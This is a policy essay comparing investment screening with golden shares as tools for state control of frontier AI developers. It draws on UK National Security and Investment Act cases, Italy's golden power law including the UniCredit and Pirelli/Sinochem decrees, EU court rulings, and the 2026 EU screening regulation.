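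Nexperia therefore owned the whole factory for 32 months before giving it up. Another company could still run the plant afterwards, but on the same timeline the owner of an AI developer would have had 16 months to copy the weights before the order came. The Newport deal could close without approval only because it predated mandatory notification, and a similar purchase today would need approval first.

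### Vodafone's national security committee

Few final orders block a deal. The January 2024 order on Vodafone and the Emirates Telecommunications Group (e&) shows how close a screening condition can come to a golden share. e& held about 14.6 percent of Vodafone, far below the first shareholding threshold, but the Act applied because a 2023 strategic relationship agreement gave e&'s chief executive a seat on Vodafone's board.

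The government allowed the agreement but required Vodafone to set up a national security committee to oversee its work that affects the UK's security. US Steel has a similar committee, and neither requires the state to own any part of the company.

Other orders contain conditions that look even more like reserved powers. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *More screenings, but fewer interventions*, lists four recurring kinds: keeping capabilities or assets in the UK, sharing and protecting information, corporate governance requirements, and a duty to notify the government of further transfers, disposals or ownership changes and obtain its approval. The duty to obtain approval gives the government an effective veto over those changes. If an AI developer accepted all four as conditions of an investment, a British minister would have much of the power that a golden share would have given.

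The state's position would still be weaker in some respects. It would have no director of its own unless the order provided for one, and its rights would cover only the risks that the investment created. The public would also know less about the order than it does about US Steel's charter, because ministers publish a notice that summarises each final order and can leave out anything that would harm commercial interests or national security.

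### The 2025–26 record and what it says about strictness

The government received 1,324 notifications between April 2025 and March 2026, up from 1,143, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). It finished reviewing 1,220 and cleared 95.6 percent of them without a call-in. The table uses Macfarlanes' compilation of the official annual reports.

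| April to March | Notifications reviewed | Call-ins | Deals abandoned after call-in | Final orders | Prohibitions among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 766 | 65 | 11 | 15 | 5 |
| 2023–24 | 847 | 41 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024–25 | 1,079 | 56 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| 2025–26 | 1,220 | 60 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

One prohibition in a year is weak evidence of leniency, because the number of notifications depends on how broadly the sectors are defined. If the rules cover hundreds of harmless deals, the clearance rate will be high however severely officials treat the rest. The count of prohibitions also leaves out buyers who withdraw after a call-in and those who never make an offer. Macfarlanes wonders whether the five prohibitions of the first year deterred riskier buyers, though there is no way to count the deals that didn't happen.

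The fall from 17 final orders to nine doesn't show much either. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026), another law firm's reading, suggests that the government may be intervening more selectively. That is possible, but the number had earlier fallen from 15 to five and then risen to 17, and RUSI notes that the share of notified deals called in has barely moved in three years. The contents of the conditions would be a better measure of strictness than the number of orders, but the public sees only summaries of them.

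The figures show that British buyers are not exempt. Buyers with UK links accounted for 72 percent of accepted notifications, 52 percent of call-ins and five of the nine final orders, according to Clifford Chance. Those five orders did not necessarily all involve purely British buyers, because an acquisition can have several acquirers and an acquirer can have several origins, and some of the deals also involved foreign investors. Chinese-linked buyers accounted for few notifications but 30 percent of call-ins and three final orders.

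The record offers little guidance for a frontier AI developer. Call-ins touched every sector except synthetic biology, so at least one involved AI, but AI isn't among the sectors Clifford Chance lists for the year's final orders. Most of those orders concerned advanced materials.

### The AI sector and its reform

Whether a purchase needs approval in advance depends on the sector definitions, and the one for AI is narrower than its name suggests. *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), the regulations that contain it, first define AI broadly, as technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive its environment, interpret data in a way that approximates cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions towards a specific objective. A company is in the sector if it researches AI, or develops or produces goods,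 software or technology that use it. But it must do so for at least one of three purposes:

- identifying or tracking objects, people or events
- advanced robotics
- cyber security

It must also carry on the activity in the UK. An American developer with a research laboratory in London can be in the sector, but one with only a London sales office is not.

The three purposes made sense when most AI systems had a single use. A developer of general-purpose models could argue that it trains them for none of the three. That argument would be weak for a company that sells its models as tools for finding security flaws, and a careful buyer would notify anyway, because the purchase would be void if the buyer guessed wrong. Still, whether notification is mandatory should not depend on how a frontier developer describes its own product.

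The government consulted on new definitions from July to October 2025. It proposed to exclude companies that only use off-the-shelf AI internally and to include those whose development work creates or improves AI capabilities. Some respondents thought the draft would still catch routine business, and some wanted a threshold based on computing power. The government responded on 12 March 2026 in its *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). The AI sector will cover only entities that create or modify AI systems themselves. It will exclude companies that use licensed third-party AI and those that only make certain modifications or run tests during routine deployment. The government also said it would reconsider which kinds of testing matter for national security. Its list of revisions does not include a computing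 threshold.

This narrows the sector for most businesses but probably widens it for a frontier developer, since "create" describes training new models and the awkward question about purposes would matter much less. The effect on the overall caseload is uncertain. The government estimated that all the changes across the sectors would result in between about 10 fewer and about 35 more notifications a year, according to Taylor Wessing (2026).

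These changes were not yet law by the autumn. The government said in March that it would lay the regulations before Parliament later in the year, and in July that it still intended to. On 28 September RUSI still described the changes as subject to secondary legislation, so the 2021 definition still applied then. Anyone planning a deal would need to check whether Parliament has since approved the new one.

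### When there is no acquisition

If the London developer's founders keep their shares and license nothing, the minister can't use the Act to stop them from replacing the chief executive, rewriting the charter, training the next model in another country, or withholding a model that the government wants. The minister can demand information only in connection with functions under the Act. A rival that hires the research team one by one acquires no shares, and it acquires no right in the developer's assets unless it also takes a licence.

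If a developer publishes its model weights under an open licence, every company that downloads them gains a right to use an asset, so on a literal reading of the Act each download might be a trigger event. This hardly matters in practice, because the minister would have to call in each download separately, after it had happened.

Ministers cannot use the Act to review Google's purchase of DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI laboratory, because the purchase took place in 2014 and the Act covers deals only as far back as November 2020. Even if the Act had been in force, the purchase might not have needed approval under the 2021 definition, since DeepMind was then best known for a program that learned to play Atari games. A minister could still have called it in, and might have asked for conditions on where the research took place. If Google sold DeepMind today, the sale would be a trigger event.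 A transfer between companies in the same group can also be one, although the government plans to exempt internal reorganisations from mandatory notification. If Google moved DeepMind's researchers to California without changing its ownership, the minister would have no deal to review.

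## Italy's golden power: how screening replaced golden shares

Italy is a clear example of investment screening replacing golden shares. After EU judges ruled against its golden shares, the Italian government moved many of the powers they carried into a screening law. The law covers acquisitions, but it also lets the government veto certain decisions by a company's board or shareholders when no shares change hands. Under the British Act, a minister can intervene only when somebody acquires a company, a stake or an asset.

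### The powers that Italy lost

When Italy privatised its large state companies in the 1990s, Decree-Law 332 of 1994 let the government write special powers into their charters. The Treasury could oppose the purchase of a large stake and agreements among large shareholders. It could also veto resolutions to merge or dissolve the company or move its seat abroad, and appoint a director. These powers worked like a golden share because they didn't depend on how many shares the state still owned. They covered Eni and Enel in energy, the defence group Finmeccanica and Telecom Italia.

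The EU Court of Justice ruled against Italy's golden share system in 2000. The government responded in 2004 with a decree that named the dangers that would justify using the powers, such as a threat to energy supplies or national defence. On 26 March 2009, in Case C-326/07, the court ruled against that version too, because it did not set out the criteria of general interest well enough (Agence Europe, 2009). Eight months later, Italy still had to be reminded to comply (European Commission, *Free movement of capital*, 2009).

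### What the EU court requires of a golden share

These rulings bind any EU government that would like a golden share in an AI developer. The EU treaties protect the free movement of capital and the freedom to establish a business in another member state. A state veto can restrict both, since it may put investors off even if the government never uses it. Gasperi, Opromolla and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate M and A 2026*, list the four conditions that such a restriction must meet. It must not discriminate, it must be justified by an interest such as public security, it must be suitable for achieving its aim, and it must be proportionate, going no further than necessary. In the golden share cases, the judges also required rules precise enough for investors to tell when the state will step in.

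France's golden share in Elf Aquitaine required anyone who wanted to exceed certain shareholdings to get a minister's approval. On 4 June 2002, the European Court of Justice accepted that France could protect its oil supplies in a crisis, but it ruled against the share because investors could not know on what grounds the minister would refuse.

The Court upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies. A Belgian minister could oppose the transfer of strategic assets such as pipelines, and some management decisions about them, but only if they threatened the country's energy policy. The companies had to give notice of a transfer but didn't need prior permission. The minister had to act within strict time limits and give written reasons, which a court could review.

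A golden share that let a minister veto "any decision affecting national security" at an AI developer would resemble the French one. A share modelled on the Belgian case would list the assets it covers, such as the weights of models above a stated capability, and the dangers that justify a refusal. US Steel's charter would probably fail in Europe because, although its list of reserved acts is precise, its reported terms don't limit the president's reasons for refusing consent.

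The Court has also closed some ways around the test. In 2006 it ruled against special shares that the Dutch state held in its former telephone and postal companies under ordinary company law, because the state was still acting as a public authority. In 2007 it held that the treaty precludes an Italian rule that let the City of Milan, with 33.4 percent of the energy company AEM, keep appointing directors directly after losing its majority. *Recent Golden Share Cases in the Jurisprudence of the Court of Justice* reports that the Commission considered special rights lawful only exceptionally and under strict conditions. Britain has left the EU, so it could take its golden share in Royal Mail in 2025 without passing this test.

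### Decree-Law 21 of 2012

Decree-Law 21 of 15 March 2012 replaced the charter rights, which covered a few privatised companies, with a general law covering any company with strategic assets in the listed sectors. At first these were defence and national security, energy, transport and communications. A 2019 decree-law added contracts for 5G equipment, and a 2020 decree-law extended the system to the sectors in the EU's first screening regulation, including AI.

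The decree gives the government three powers. It can attach conditions to a purchase of shares, oppose the purchase, and veto company resolutions or set conditions on them. Each power requires a threat of serious harm to a public interest that the decree protects, and the government may block a purchase only if conditions would not be enough. If the government opposes a purchase, the buyer loses the votes attached to the shares and has to sell them within a year.

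The new law keeps many of the state's powers under golden shares, including vetoes on mergers and on moving the company abroad. The state no longer has a special right to appoint a director, so it must get its information from notifications and from reports required by the conditions it imposes.

The reform left the state's ordinary shareholdings alone. Directly or through a state lender, Italy still owns about 30 percent of Eni and of Leonardo (formerly Finmeccanica) and nearly a quarter of Enel, and it chooses most of their directors by voting like any other shareholder. Telecom Italia is a better test of screening because the state had sold its stake. In 2017 the government used the golden power to impose conditions on the company and its French shareholder Vivendi. By 2025 the state-controlled postal company, Poste Italiane, had become its largest shareholder. Italy's experience shows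 that a screening law can replace special vetoes. It is much less clear that the law also replaced the influence that comes with ownership, which the state lacks at a typical AI developer because it owns no shares.

### A company resolution as a trigger event

A company with strategic assets must notify the government of resolutions to merge or split, sell a business or subsidiary, move its seat abroad, or give others the use of its assets, including intangible ones. It must notify within ten days and before carrying out the resolution. A board decision can therefore be a trigger event even if the owners stay the same. This makes the golden power a hybrid of screening and a golden share, because the state still has to wait for a trigger event, but that event can be a decision that would normally fall under a golden share's reserved powers.

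About 17 percent of golden power notifications in 2025 concerned company resolutions, a category that includes capital increases and changes to a company's charter or purpose, according to the prime minister's office's annual report to parliament (Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri, *Relazione annuale alle Camere in materia di poteri speciali sugli assetti societari*, 2026). When the rocket maker Avio decided to raise new capital that year, for example, the government imposed conditions on the increase.

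Another case comes close to a transfer of model weights. Manta Aircraft, an Italian start-up, planned a joint venture in China with Shenyang Aviation Industry Group, which was to finance two prototypes of a civil aircraft. Nobody was buying Manta, but it would supply the technology and the Chinese side would control the venture. The government vetoed the plan in October 2024. In June 2025 the regional administrative court for Lazio, which hears challenges to golden power decisions, upheld the veto. It treated the case as technology leaving the EU and found that the EU's rules on incoming investment did not apply. It also held that the company's size did not matter. Manta has appealed.

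In December 2025 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, limited the government's use of the golden power. The government had attached conditions when Cedacri extended a pledge over its shares as security for a bond. The court annulled the conditions because the owners kept their voting rights, so nobody else had gained control. It held that only transactions that change the ownership, control, availability or use of strategic assets need notification, and that courts must read the list of these transactions strictly, partly to avoid a conflict with EU law.

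Appointing a new chief executive changes none of those things, and neither does deciding to withhold a model. Publishing a model's weights arguably does change who can use an asset, but a government that relied on this argument would have to persuade judges who have just adopted a strict reading. Companies whose strategic assets are in AI also have a narrower duty to notify resolutions than defence companies do, mainly covering dealings that benefit someone outside the EU.

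### Thresholds, deadlines and AI

The notification thresholds for share purchases depend on the sector and the buyer. In a listed defence company, buyers must notify the government when their stake passes 3 percent, and again at several steps up to 50 percent. In the other sectors, a buyer from outside the EU must do so at 10 percent if the investment is worth at least €1 million, and again at 15, 20, 25 and 50 percent.

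Outside defence, buyers from within the EU, including Italians, must notify a purchase only if they take control of a company in communications, energy, transport, health, food or finance. AI isn't on that list. If a French or Italian group bought an Italian AI developer with no defence assets, the purchase could fall outside the golden power, whereas the British Act covers buyers of any nationality.

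The government has 45 days from a complete notification to decide. It can pause this period to ask the parties for information, and again to ask third parties. If it doesn't answer in time, the deal is cleared, although in 2025 officials answered every notification. Since 2022 companies have been able to ask for an informal ruling beforehand, through pre-notification. A company that fails to notify risks a fine of up to twice the value of the deal.

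A December 2020 decree lists the strategic assets in the newer sectors, including AI. AI accounted for 3.5 percent of the notifications that fell within the law in 2025, or about 16 cases, fewer than data processing or cyber security and slightly more than transport.

### The 2025 figures

Companies submitted 1,081 transactions in 2025, up from 835 the year before. Of these, 178 were pre-notifications and 903 were full notifications.

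| Result of the 2025 notifications | Number |
|---|---|
| Outside the scope of the law | 443 |
| Cleared without conditions | 404 |
| 5G plan approved without conditions | 6 |
| 5G plan approved with conditions | 15 |
| Other deal or resolution approved with conditions | 29 |
| Opposed or vetoed | 2 |
| Withdrawn or sent back as incomplete | 4 |

Excluding 5G plans, the Italian government intervened in 31 of 877 cases, or 3.5 percent. In Britain, final orders in 2025–26 amounted to less than one percent of the notifications reviewed. Italy looks stricter, but the definitions differ so much that the comparison shows little more than that Italy is more willing to attach conditions. The Italian conditions would suit an AI developer fairly well. Security of supply, protection of know-how and continuity of operations each made up 19 percent of them, and protection of research and development made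 up 9 percent.

One of the two refusals blocked American buyers. In August 2025 the government stopped a Luxembourg company set up by Trumar Capital from buying 70 percent of Tekne, which makes military vehicles and electronics. The Luxembourg company would then have passed to Nuburu, another US company. Officials concluded that imposing conditions on the deal would not effectively protect the supply of Tekne's products.

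The figures also leave out deals that companies reshape in advance. ADVANT Nctm's *Golden Power* describes how the truck maker Iveco split off its defence business and sold it to Leonardo before its own sale, to make approval easier.

### UniCredit and Banco BPM

Critics say that Italian governments use the golden power for industrial policy, to decide who owns which company and where money is invested, and not only for security. The best evidence is a deal between two Italian banks. UniCredit had offered its own shares in exchange for all those of its rival Banco BPM, and on 18 April 2025 the government approved the offer on four main conditions:

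- keep the ratio of loans to deposits in Italy unchanged for five years
- not reduce the two banks' lending to infrastructure and similar projects
- keep the share of Italian securities in the investments of Anima, Banco BPM's fund manager, and support Anima's growth
- end all business in Russia within nine months

Giorgia Meloni's government cited UniCredit's Russian business as the security concern raised by UniCredit's bid for Banco BPM. But the government also hoped to combine Banco BPM and Monte dei Paschi di Siena into a third large banking group, and the takeover would have ended that plan, according to Fortune's *UniCredit withdraws offer to buy rival Banco BPM* (2025).

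On 12 July 2025 the Lazio court annulled part of the decree, and UniCredit claimed a victory. Fortune's *EU warns Italy over meddling in UniCredit's Banco BPM takeover* (2025) reported that the judges had struck down the conditions on the loan ratio and on project lending, but they objected only to how long the conditions would last. The government had not done the analysis to support the five-year term of the first, and the second had no time limit. The judges considered both measures legitimate and left the government free to reissue them with a better-justified duration. They upheld the conditions on Anima and Russia in full.

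The judgment also bars a government from using the golden power for purely economic reasons. The government must show that a primary interest of the state is threatened, that no ordinary instrument would serve the same purpose, and that its response is proportionate. The judges still accepted that protecting national savings, and credit for small firms and households, could be a matter of security. By the same reasoning, a government could probably present domestic access to AI models as a security interest.

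UniCredit withdrew its offer later that month and complained of continuing uncertainty about how the golden power applied. The government had never opposed the purchase. In the official figures the case counts as an approval with conditions, so the low number of refusals understates the effect of the law.

In July 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Italy had breached Article 21 of the EU Merger Regulation, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Unicredit and Banco Bpm under special observation awaiting ops decisions*. Article 21 reserves the review of large mergers to the Commission and lets a member state intervene only to protect legitimate interests such as public security. In November the Commission opened infringement proceedings against Italy over its golden power law, according to Euronews' *European Commission challenges Italy over 'golden power' on mergers* (2025).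 The Commission argued that the law restricted free movement and overlapped with the European Central Bank's exclusive powers over banks, Eunews reported.

Italy responded with Law No. 4 of 15 January 2026. In finance, the government must now wait for the Commission and the central bank to finish their reviews before using its powers. It can still intervene afterwards if it thinks they have left national interests unprotected. D'Amario, Valoti and Lobaccaro, in *Reforming the Italian FDI regime*, doubt that the new procedure would necessarily have changed the outcome for UniCredit. When they wrote in late February 2026, the press was reporting that the Commission viewed the reform favourably, though the Commission could still find it insufficient. UniCredit dropped its appeal on 9 April. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, closed the case on 28 May without ruling on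 the conditions, so the Lazio judgment stands.

### The government's defence

The Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri defends its record mainly with numbers, reporting that the government intervened in about one notification in 20, met every deadline and rarely issued refusals. It adds that many conditions began as commitments the companies had offered. The office takes the small amount of litigation as a sign that the government used its powers prudently.

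The Lazio court found that the 2012 golden power law had fixed the faults of the old golden shares, because its restrictions rest on objective and specific criteria. In May 2025 the Council of State rejected Telecom Italia's challenge to the 2017 conditions and held that the system was compatible with EU law.

The legal argument is stronger than the one from numbers. A low rate of intervention is weak evidence when nearly half the notifications fall outside the law, and a single case like UniCredit's matters more to investors than hundreds of routine clearances. Lawsuits may also be rare because judges annul decisions only for procedural faults, factual mistakes or manifest unreasonableness, so a company that doubts the government's judgment has little reason to sue. *Mercato, concorrenza, regole e poteri speciali in un contesto geopolitico instabile* (2026) describes businesses as highly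 uncertain about what officials will consider strategic or a danger to national security.

Assonime's *Documento programmatico Golden Power 2025* (2025), a set of proposals from the association of Italian companies, would exempt purely Italian and intra-EU deals from much of the law and require the government to give fuller reasons for its decisions. The exemption would have covered UniCredit's bid for Banco BPM. It would also confirm the existing gap in the screening of domestic takeovers of AI companies.

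The evidence from 2025 supports the charge that the UniCredit decree was industrial policy, since only its condition on Russia had an obvious link to security. The published defence cases are different because they mostly concern supplies for the armed forces.

### What the revised EU regulation requires for AI

Screening is about to become compulsory across the EU under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on the screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2026), Regulation 2026/1386, which replaces the 2019 regulation. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 26 June 2026 and will apply in full from 17 January 2028, although some preparatory provisions have applied since July, according to Cuatrecasas' *New EU Regulation on the screening of foreign investments* (2026). All 27 member states already have a screening law, and Cyprus was the last to introduce one, in April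 2026, according to Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026). The main change is therefore a common list of sectors in which foreign investors need approval before they complete a deal.

The AI entry in that list fits a frontier developer better than the current British definition does. It covers research on and development of general-purpose models that have "systemic risk", a category in the EU's AI Act, or are suited to space or defence uses. The AI Act presumes systemic risk when a model took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, and today's frontier models are well above that. The text agreed by the European Parliament and Council (2026) justifies prior approval on the grounds that once an investor has gained access to sensitive technology, the harm may be irreversible and later intervention ineffective. This reasoning applies directly to model weights.

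The regulation covers investors who can materially influence a company through shares, votes, board seats, contracts or their position as suppliers. A foreign cloud provider on which a developer depends could qualify with a small stake. Purely financial holdings are exempt, as are EU investors not controlled from outside the EU. The regulation also doesn't cover company resolutions, which Italy's rules do cover. Member states may go further than the regulation, as Italy does, but each state makes its own decisions, and these must satisfy the treaty test that the old golden shares failed.

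Under the regulation, member states may also count a golden share as evidence that a foreign government controls an investor, and they must notify the Commission and one another of investments by state-controlled investors in the listed sectors. If the US government took a golden share in an American AI developer, that developer could face closer scrutiny when buying a European one.

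## Pirelli: how Italy curbed Sinochem without owning a share

The Italian government usually uses its golden power to rule on a single deal. At Pirelli, the Milan tyre maker, the government twice changed the balance of power between long-standing shareholders, in 2023 and 2026.

The larger shareholder was Sinochem, a Chinese state-owned chemicals group. It held its stake through a chain of subsidiaries that includes China National Tire & Rubber Corporation (CNRC) and ends with Marco Polo, an Italian company and the registered owner of the shares. The smaller shareholder was Camfin, the holding company of Marco Tronchetti Provera, who has led Pirelli since 1992. The government wanted to protect Cyber Tyre, Pirelli's system of sensors inside a tyre that collect data on its condition, the driver's habits and the road surface.

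### 2015: a purchase outside the law

The Chinese company ChemChina, which later became part of Sinochem, bought into Pirelli in 2015 in a deal that Affaritaliani (2023) put at about €7.1 billion. Italy's golden power law, passed three years earlier, did not then cover tyre makers, so the purchase did not trigger a government review.

The law began to cover Pirelli's technology about five years later. According to fDi Intelligence, rule changes since the pandemic require companies with critical technologies, including tyre sensors, to notify the government of changes in their control structure. But the Chinese side was already the largest shareholder, so the government could review that position only if something new happened.

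### 2023: the renewal of a shareholder pact

Sinochem and Camfin ran Pirelli under a shareholder pact, a contract that settled whom they would nominate to the board and how they would vote. Such pacts expire after three years under Italian law, so the two sides had to keep renewing theirs. They signed a new version in May 2022, to take effect a year later. Fonte, Za and colleagues reported in *Pirelli chief cannot be chosen by Chinese largest investor, Italy government rules* that, from 2026, the new pact would have moved the power to choose the chief executive from Tronchetti Provera to a board with a Chinese majority.

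The renewal of the pact, which CNRC notified to the government on 6 March 2023, triggered the golden power even though no shares had been bought or sold. According to fDi Intelligence, Italy had never before used the power outside the context of an investment.

The cabinet decided on 15 June. The Italian Government (2023) presented the result as a green light for the pact, subject to conditions. As Pirelli (2023) listed them, the main ones were:

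- Camfin alone names the candidate for chief executive, and every director with executive powers comes from Camfin's nominees.
- Camfin picks four of the 12 directors elected from the majority list. That leaves eight for Sinochem. Minority shareholders elect the other three.
- Only the chief executive can propose decisions on strategic assets or on appointing and dismissing key managers, and the board needs a four-fifths majority to decide otherwise.
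- CNRC may not direct Pirelli. It may not, for example, give instructions on research, pool the two groups' cash or connect their computer systems.
- Pirelli must refuse requests from bodies linked to SASAC, the agency that controls China's central state companies, if they go beyond a shareholder's normal rights. It may not share technical know-how or Cyber Tyre data with them.

The four-fifths rule let Camfin's four directors protect any proposal made by a chief executive whom Camfin had chosen. Overriding a proposal took 12 votes on the 15-member board, and Sinochem's eight directors and the three from the minority lists had 11 between them. At the time, Camfin held 14.1 percent of the shares and Sinochem 37 percent.

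Some of the protection was older and private. The pact confirmed that any shareholder resolution on Pirelli's technological know-how, or on moving its headquarters out of Milan, would need 90 percent of the share capital, so any holder of more than 10 percent could block it, according to Pirelli's *Shareholders agreement communicated pursuant to Art. 122 of Legislative Decree n. 58* (2023). Camfin had obtained by contract the kind of veto that governments usually need a golden share to get.

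The cabinet also reasoned that the risks to the technology were structural and would outlast the temporary pact. It therefore required notification of any later change in Pirelli's governance, including a failure to renew the pact, so that such a change would trigger a new review.

### April 2025: the board finds that nobody controls the company

On 28 April 2025 Pirelli's board concluded that no shareholder controlled the company. This was an accounting judgment under IFRS 10, the international standard for deciding whether an owner must include a company in its consolidated accounts. It was not a trigger event, and the government took no part in it. Five directors voted against and a sixth abstained, according to European Rubber Journal's *Pirelli ends Sinochem's 'control' to safeguard US market position* (2025). All six came from Sinochem's side, which nominally had a majority of eight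 but did not vote as a bloc.

Marco Polo objected that nothing in the 2023 decree deprived it of control and that the decree presupposed its control. Pirelli (2025) replied that the decree protected a management that Sinochem had not nominated. Both arguments have some force. Forbidding a shareholder to direct a company makes little sense unless it could otherwise do so. But a shareholder that has obeyed such a ban for two years and cannot choose the chief executive lacks most of what people normally mean by control.

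In October 2024 the government opened a proceeding to determine whether Sinochem had breached the 2023 conditions. It closed the case in September 2025 after finding no breach of the ban on organisational and functional links, according to European Rubber Journal's *Italian government clears Chinese shareholder over Pirelli governance probe* (2025).

Pirelli described the board's finding as a first but not decisive step towards meeting US rules. Washington has banned the sale of Chinese technology for connected vehicles, and Pirelli earns roughly a fifth of its revenue in the United States (Startmag, *Pirelli, here's how the Chinese from Sinochem are skidding*, 2026). A tyre that sends data to a car's computer could fall under the ban if its maker had a large Chinese shareholder.

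### January 2026: a pact that Camfin let expire

The shareholders spent the following months looking for a compromise. Mangano, in *New golden power over Pirelli, only 3 directors to the Chinese*, reconstructs three proposals:

1. Sinochem offered to freeze its voting rights for three years, through a trust or something similar, and then take them back. Soundings with the US administration reportedly showed that this would not be enough.
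2. Sinochem suggested moving the sensor business into a separate company, wholly owned by Pirelli, whose governance would keep the Chinese side from seeing the technology. Camfin thought this would destroy value.
3. Camfin proposed that Sinochem sell down from 34 to 10 percent, to investors already lined up. By some accounts the plan failed on price, because Sinochem wanted a premium for a controlling stake and such sales normally take place at the market price.

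The next trigger event was unusual because it was a non-renewal. On 23 January 2026 Camfin announced that it would let the pact expire on 18 May. Camfin notified the government on 30 January, CNRC did so on 3 February, and officials merged the two cases. CNRC's filing also proposed a separate Cyber Tyre company. Days later Pirelli's board rejected any such split by nine votes to five, according to *Pirelli board blocks Cyber Tyre spin-off* (Vimal, 2026).

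According to Fonte and Piovaccari's *Italy tightens grip on Pirelli with curbs on Sinochem stake* (2026), the government would have preferred the shareholders to settle the matter themselves. When they did not, the cabinet approved a new decree on 9 April and notified the parties the next day.

### The terms of the April 2026 decree

The harshest conditions fall on Marco Polo, as set out by Pirelli (2026):

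- It may propose at most three candidates for the 15-seat board, and two of them must be independent.
- None of the three may become chairman, vice chairman or chief executive, chair a committee or hold executive powers.
- If its list wins the most votes, it may not help to fill the remaining seats.
- These limits apply as long as it holds more than 9.99 percent of Pirelli. If the circumstances that justified them change, it can ask the government to revise them.

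The third condition closes a loophole. Shareholders in Italian companies elect boards by voting for lists of candidates, and the winning list normally supplies most of the directors. Marco Polo held 34 percent of the shares, so its list might have won even with only three names.

The decree also repeats the 2023 ban on directing Pirelli, and it widens the information barrier to cover sensitive research that has no direct link to Cyber Tyre. CNRC must tell the industry ministry about any sale of its Pirelli shares. It may not sell them to another company under SASAC, because Sinochem could otherwise pass the stake to a sister company that the decree does not name.

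One condition gives Italy a power close to the right to appoint a director, which it lost with its golden shares. Pirelli must have a director with sole responsibility for its security organisation, the unit that handles work relevant to national security. The company picks the director, but that person must hold only Italian citizenship and have security clearance, and the government must agree that he or she is suitable.

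Pirelli's summary contains no clause like the 2023 one that let Camfin name the chief executive. With Sinochem reduced to three seats, Camfin could get its candidate into the post by winning the shareholder vote.

The rule on independent candidates proved loose. Pirelli's *Slate No. 2 of candidates to compose the Board of Directors* (2026) lists Marco Polo's three candidates: CNRC's general counsel, a professor of accounting at Tsinghua University and a lawyer who was once general counsel of ChemChina. The professor and the lawyer both declared that they met the Italian independence tests for listed companies. Those tests cover a director's current and recent ties, and a government worried about a foreign state may want a stricter definition. An order for an AI developer could require that independent directors have never worked for the investor's group.

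### The June vote and the appeals

Shareholders elected the new board on 25 June with 58.07 percent of the votes. Twelve directors came from Camfin's list and three from Marco Polo's, according to Reuters' *Pirelli appoints new board dominated by company veteran Tronchetti Provera*. Sinochem went from eight seats to three, although it was still the largest shareholder, with 34.1 percent against Camfin's 26.2.

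CNRC and Marco Polo had already filed separate but identical appeals with the Lazio administrative court in early June, asking it to annul the decree, as European Rubber Journal's *Pirelli* (2026) reported. When Marco Polo submitted its list, it said that complying with the decree did not mean accepting it. By early December 2026 there were no reports of a ruling or a hearing date.

Sinochem could cite the Council of State's strict reading of the duty to notify in the Cedacri case and argue that the end of a pact does not change who controls or uses a strategic asset. Pirelli's own board had found a year earlier that nobody controlled the company, which would support that argument. The government could answer that its 2023 decree expressly required notification of non-renewal, and that CNRC itself filed a notification. The objection about duration that succeeded in the UniCredit case looks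 weaker here because the limits on Marco Polo end once its shareholding reaches a stated level.

### Two sales, and the distance to 9.99 percent

On 30 July, before the judges ruled, Sinochem sold 151,883,471 shares, 14 percent of Pirelli, at €6.50 each for about €987 million, according to Radiocor's *Pirelli*. The buyer was Lumina Crown, the investment company of Michal Strnad, a Czech billionaire who controls the defence manufacturer Czechoslovak Group. Sinochem's stake fell from 34.1 to 20.1 percent, and Camfin became the largest shareholder.

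In mid-November Sinochem sold about 70 million more shares to investors, again at €6.50, below the last closing price of €6.76. Teleborsa's *Pirelli, Sinochem scende sotto il 14%* (2026) reported that the sale took Sinochem's stake below 14 percent.

The number of shares Sinochem still has to sell can be calculated from the total in issue, which Pirelli's *Report on the Corporate Governance and Share Ownership* (2026) gives as 1,084,881,933.

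| Point in time | Shares held by Marco Polo | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 370,150,000 | 37.0% |
| Early 2026, after Pirelli issued new shares to bondholders | 370,150,000 | 34.1% |
| After the July 2026 sale | 218,266,529 | 20.1% |
| After the November 2026 sale | about 148.3 million | about 13.7% |
| Level at which the curbs lapse | about 108.4 million | 9.99% |

To reach the threshold, Sinochem would have to sell about 40 million more shares, or 3.7 percent of the company. That is a little over a quarter of its remaining stake and would bring in about €260 million at €6.50 a share. The figures are approximate because the November sale was reported only as a round number. In seven months, Sinochem's stake has fallen about 85 percent of the way from its April level to the threshold.

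The table also shows a weakness in such thresholds. Sinochem's stake fell from 37 to 34.1 percent, although it sold no shares, because holders of Pirelli's bonds converted them into new stock. AI developers need a lot of capital, so a single funding round could dilute a restricted shareholder below its threshold while it kept the same people and contacts inside the company. A drafter can avoid this by also setting a limit on the number of shares held, or by requiring the government to confirm that the conditions have ended.

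In Pirelli's summary, the 9.99 percent condition applies to the limits on Marco Polo and CNRC. It is less clear whether Pirelli's own duties, including the ban on sharing know-how and the requirement for a security director, would end at the same point.

Andrea Balloni, an analyst at Mediobanca, expects that a fall in Sinochem's stake below 10 percent could ease the limits on its governance rights and allow another investor to build a larger stake. Even if the limits lapsed, they would not leave much of a gap, because Sinochem would cause a new trigger event if it bought enough shares to reach 10 percent again.

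### What a golden share would have done differently

Italy has no golden share in Pirelli. The company's governance report confirms that no securities carry special control rights. Yet the government has obtained much of what such a share can give, including a say over one director, notice of share sales and a ban on certain buyers.

In one respect the decrees went further than most golden shares. A veto would have let the government block Pirelli's decisions one at a time, but Sinochem's eight directors could still have asked questions and read the board papers. The 2026 decree removed most of them. Sinochem kept its shares but lost the influence that a one-third stake normally brings.

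Neither decree gives a minister a veto over Pirelli's own decisions. The four-fifths rule of 2023 gave the blocking votes to Camfin's directors, and the 2026 decree left the board to Camfin, which could win the shareholder vote without Sinochem. The arrangement works for the state as long as Tronchetti Provera and his successors want what the state wants. If they decided to sell the Cyber Tyre business, the government would have to rely on its general power over company resolutions, and it would have nothing to review if they merely neglected the business. A golden share covering the technology would bind Camfin as much as Sinochem.

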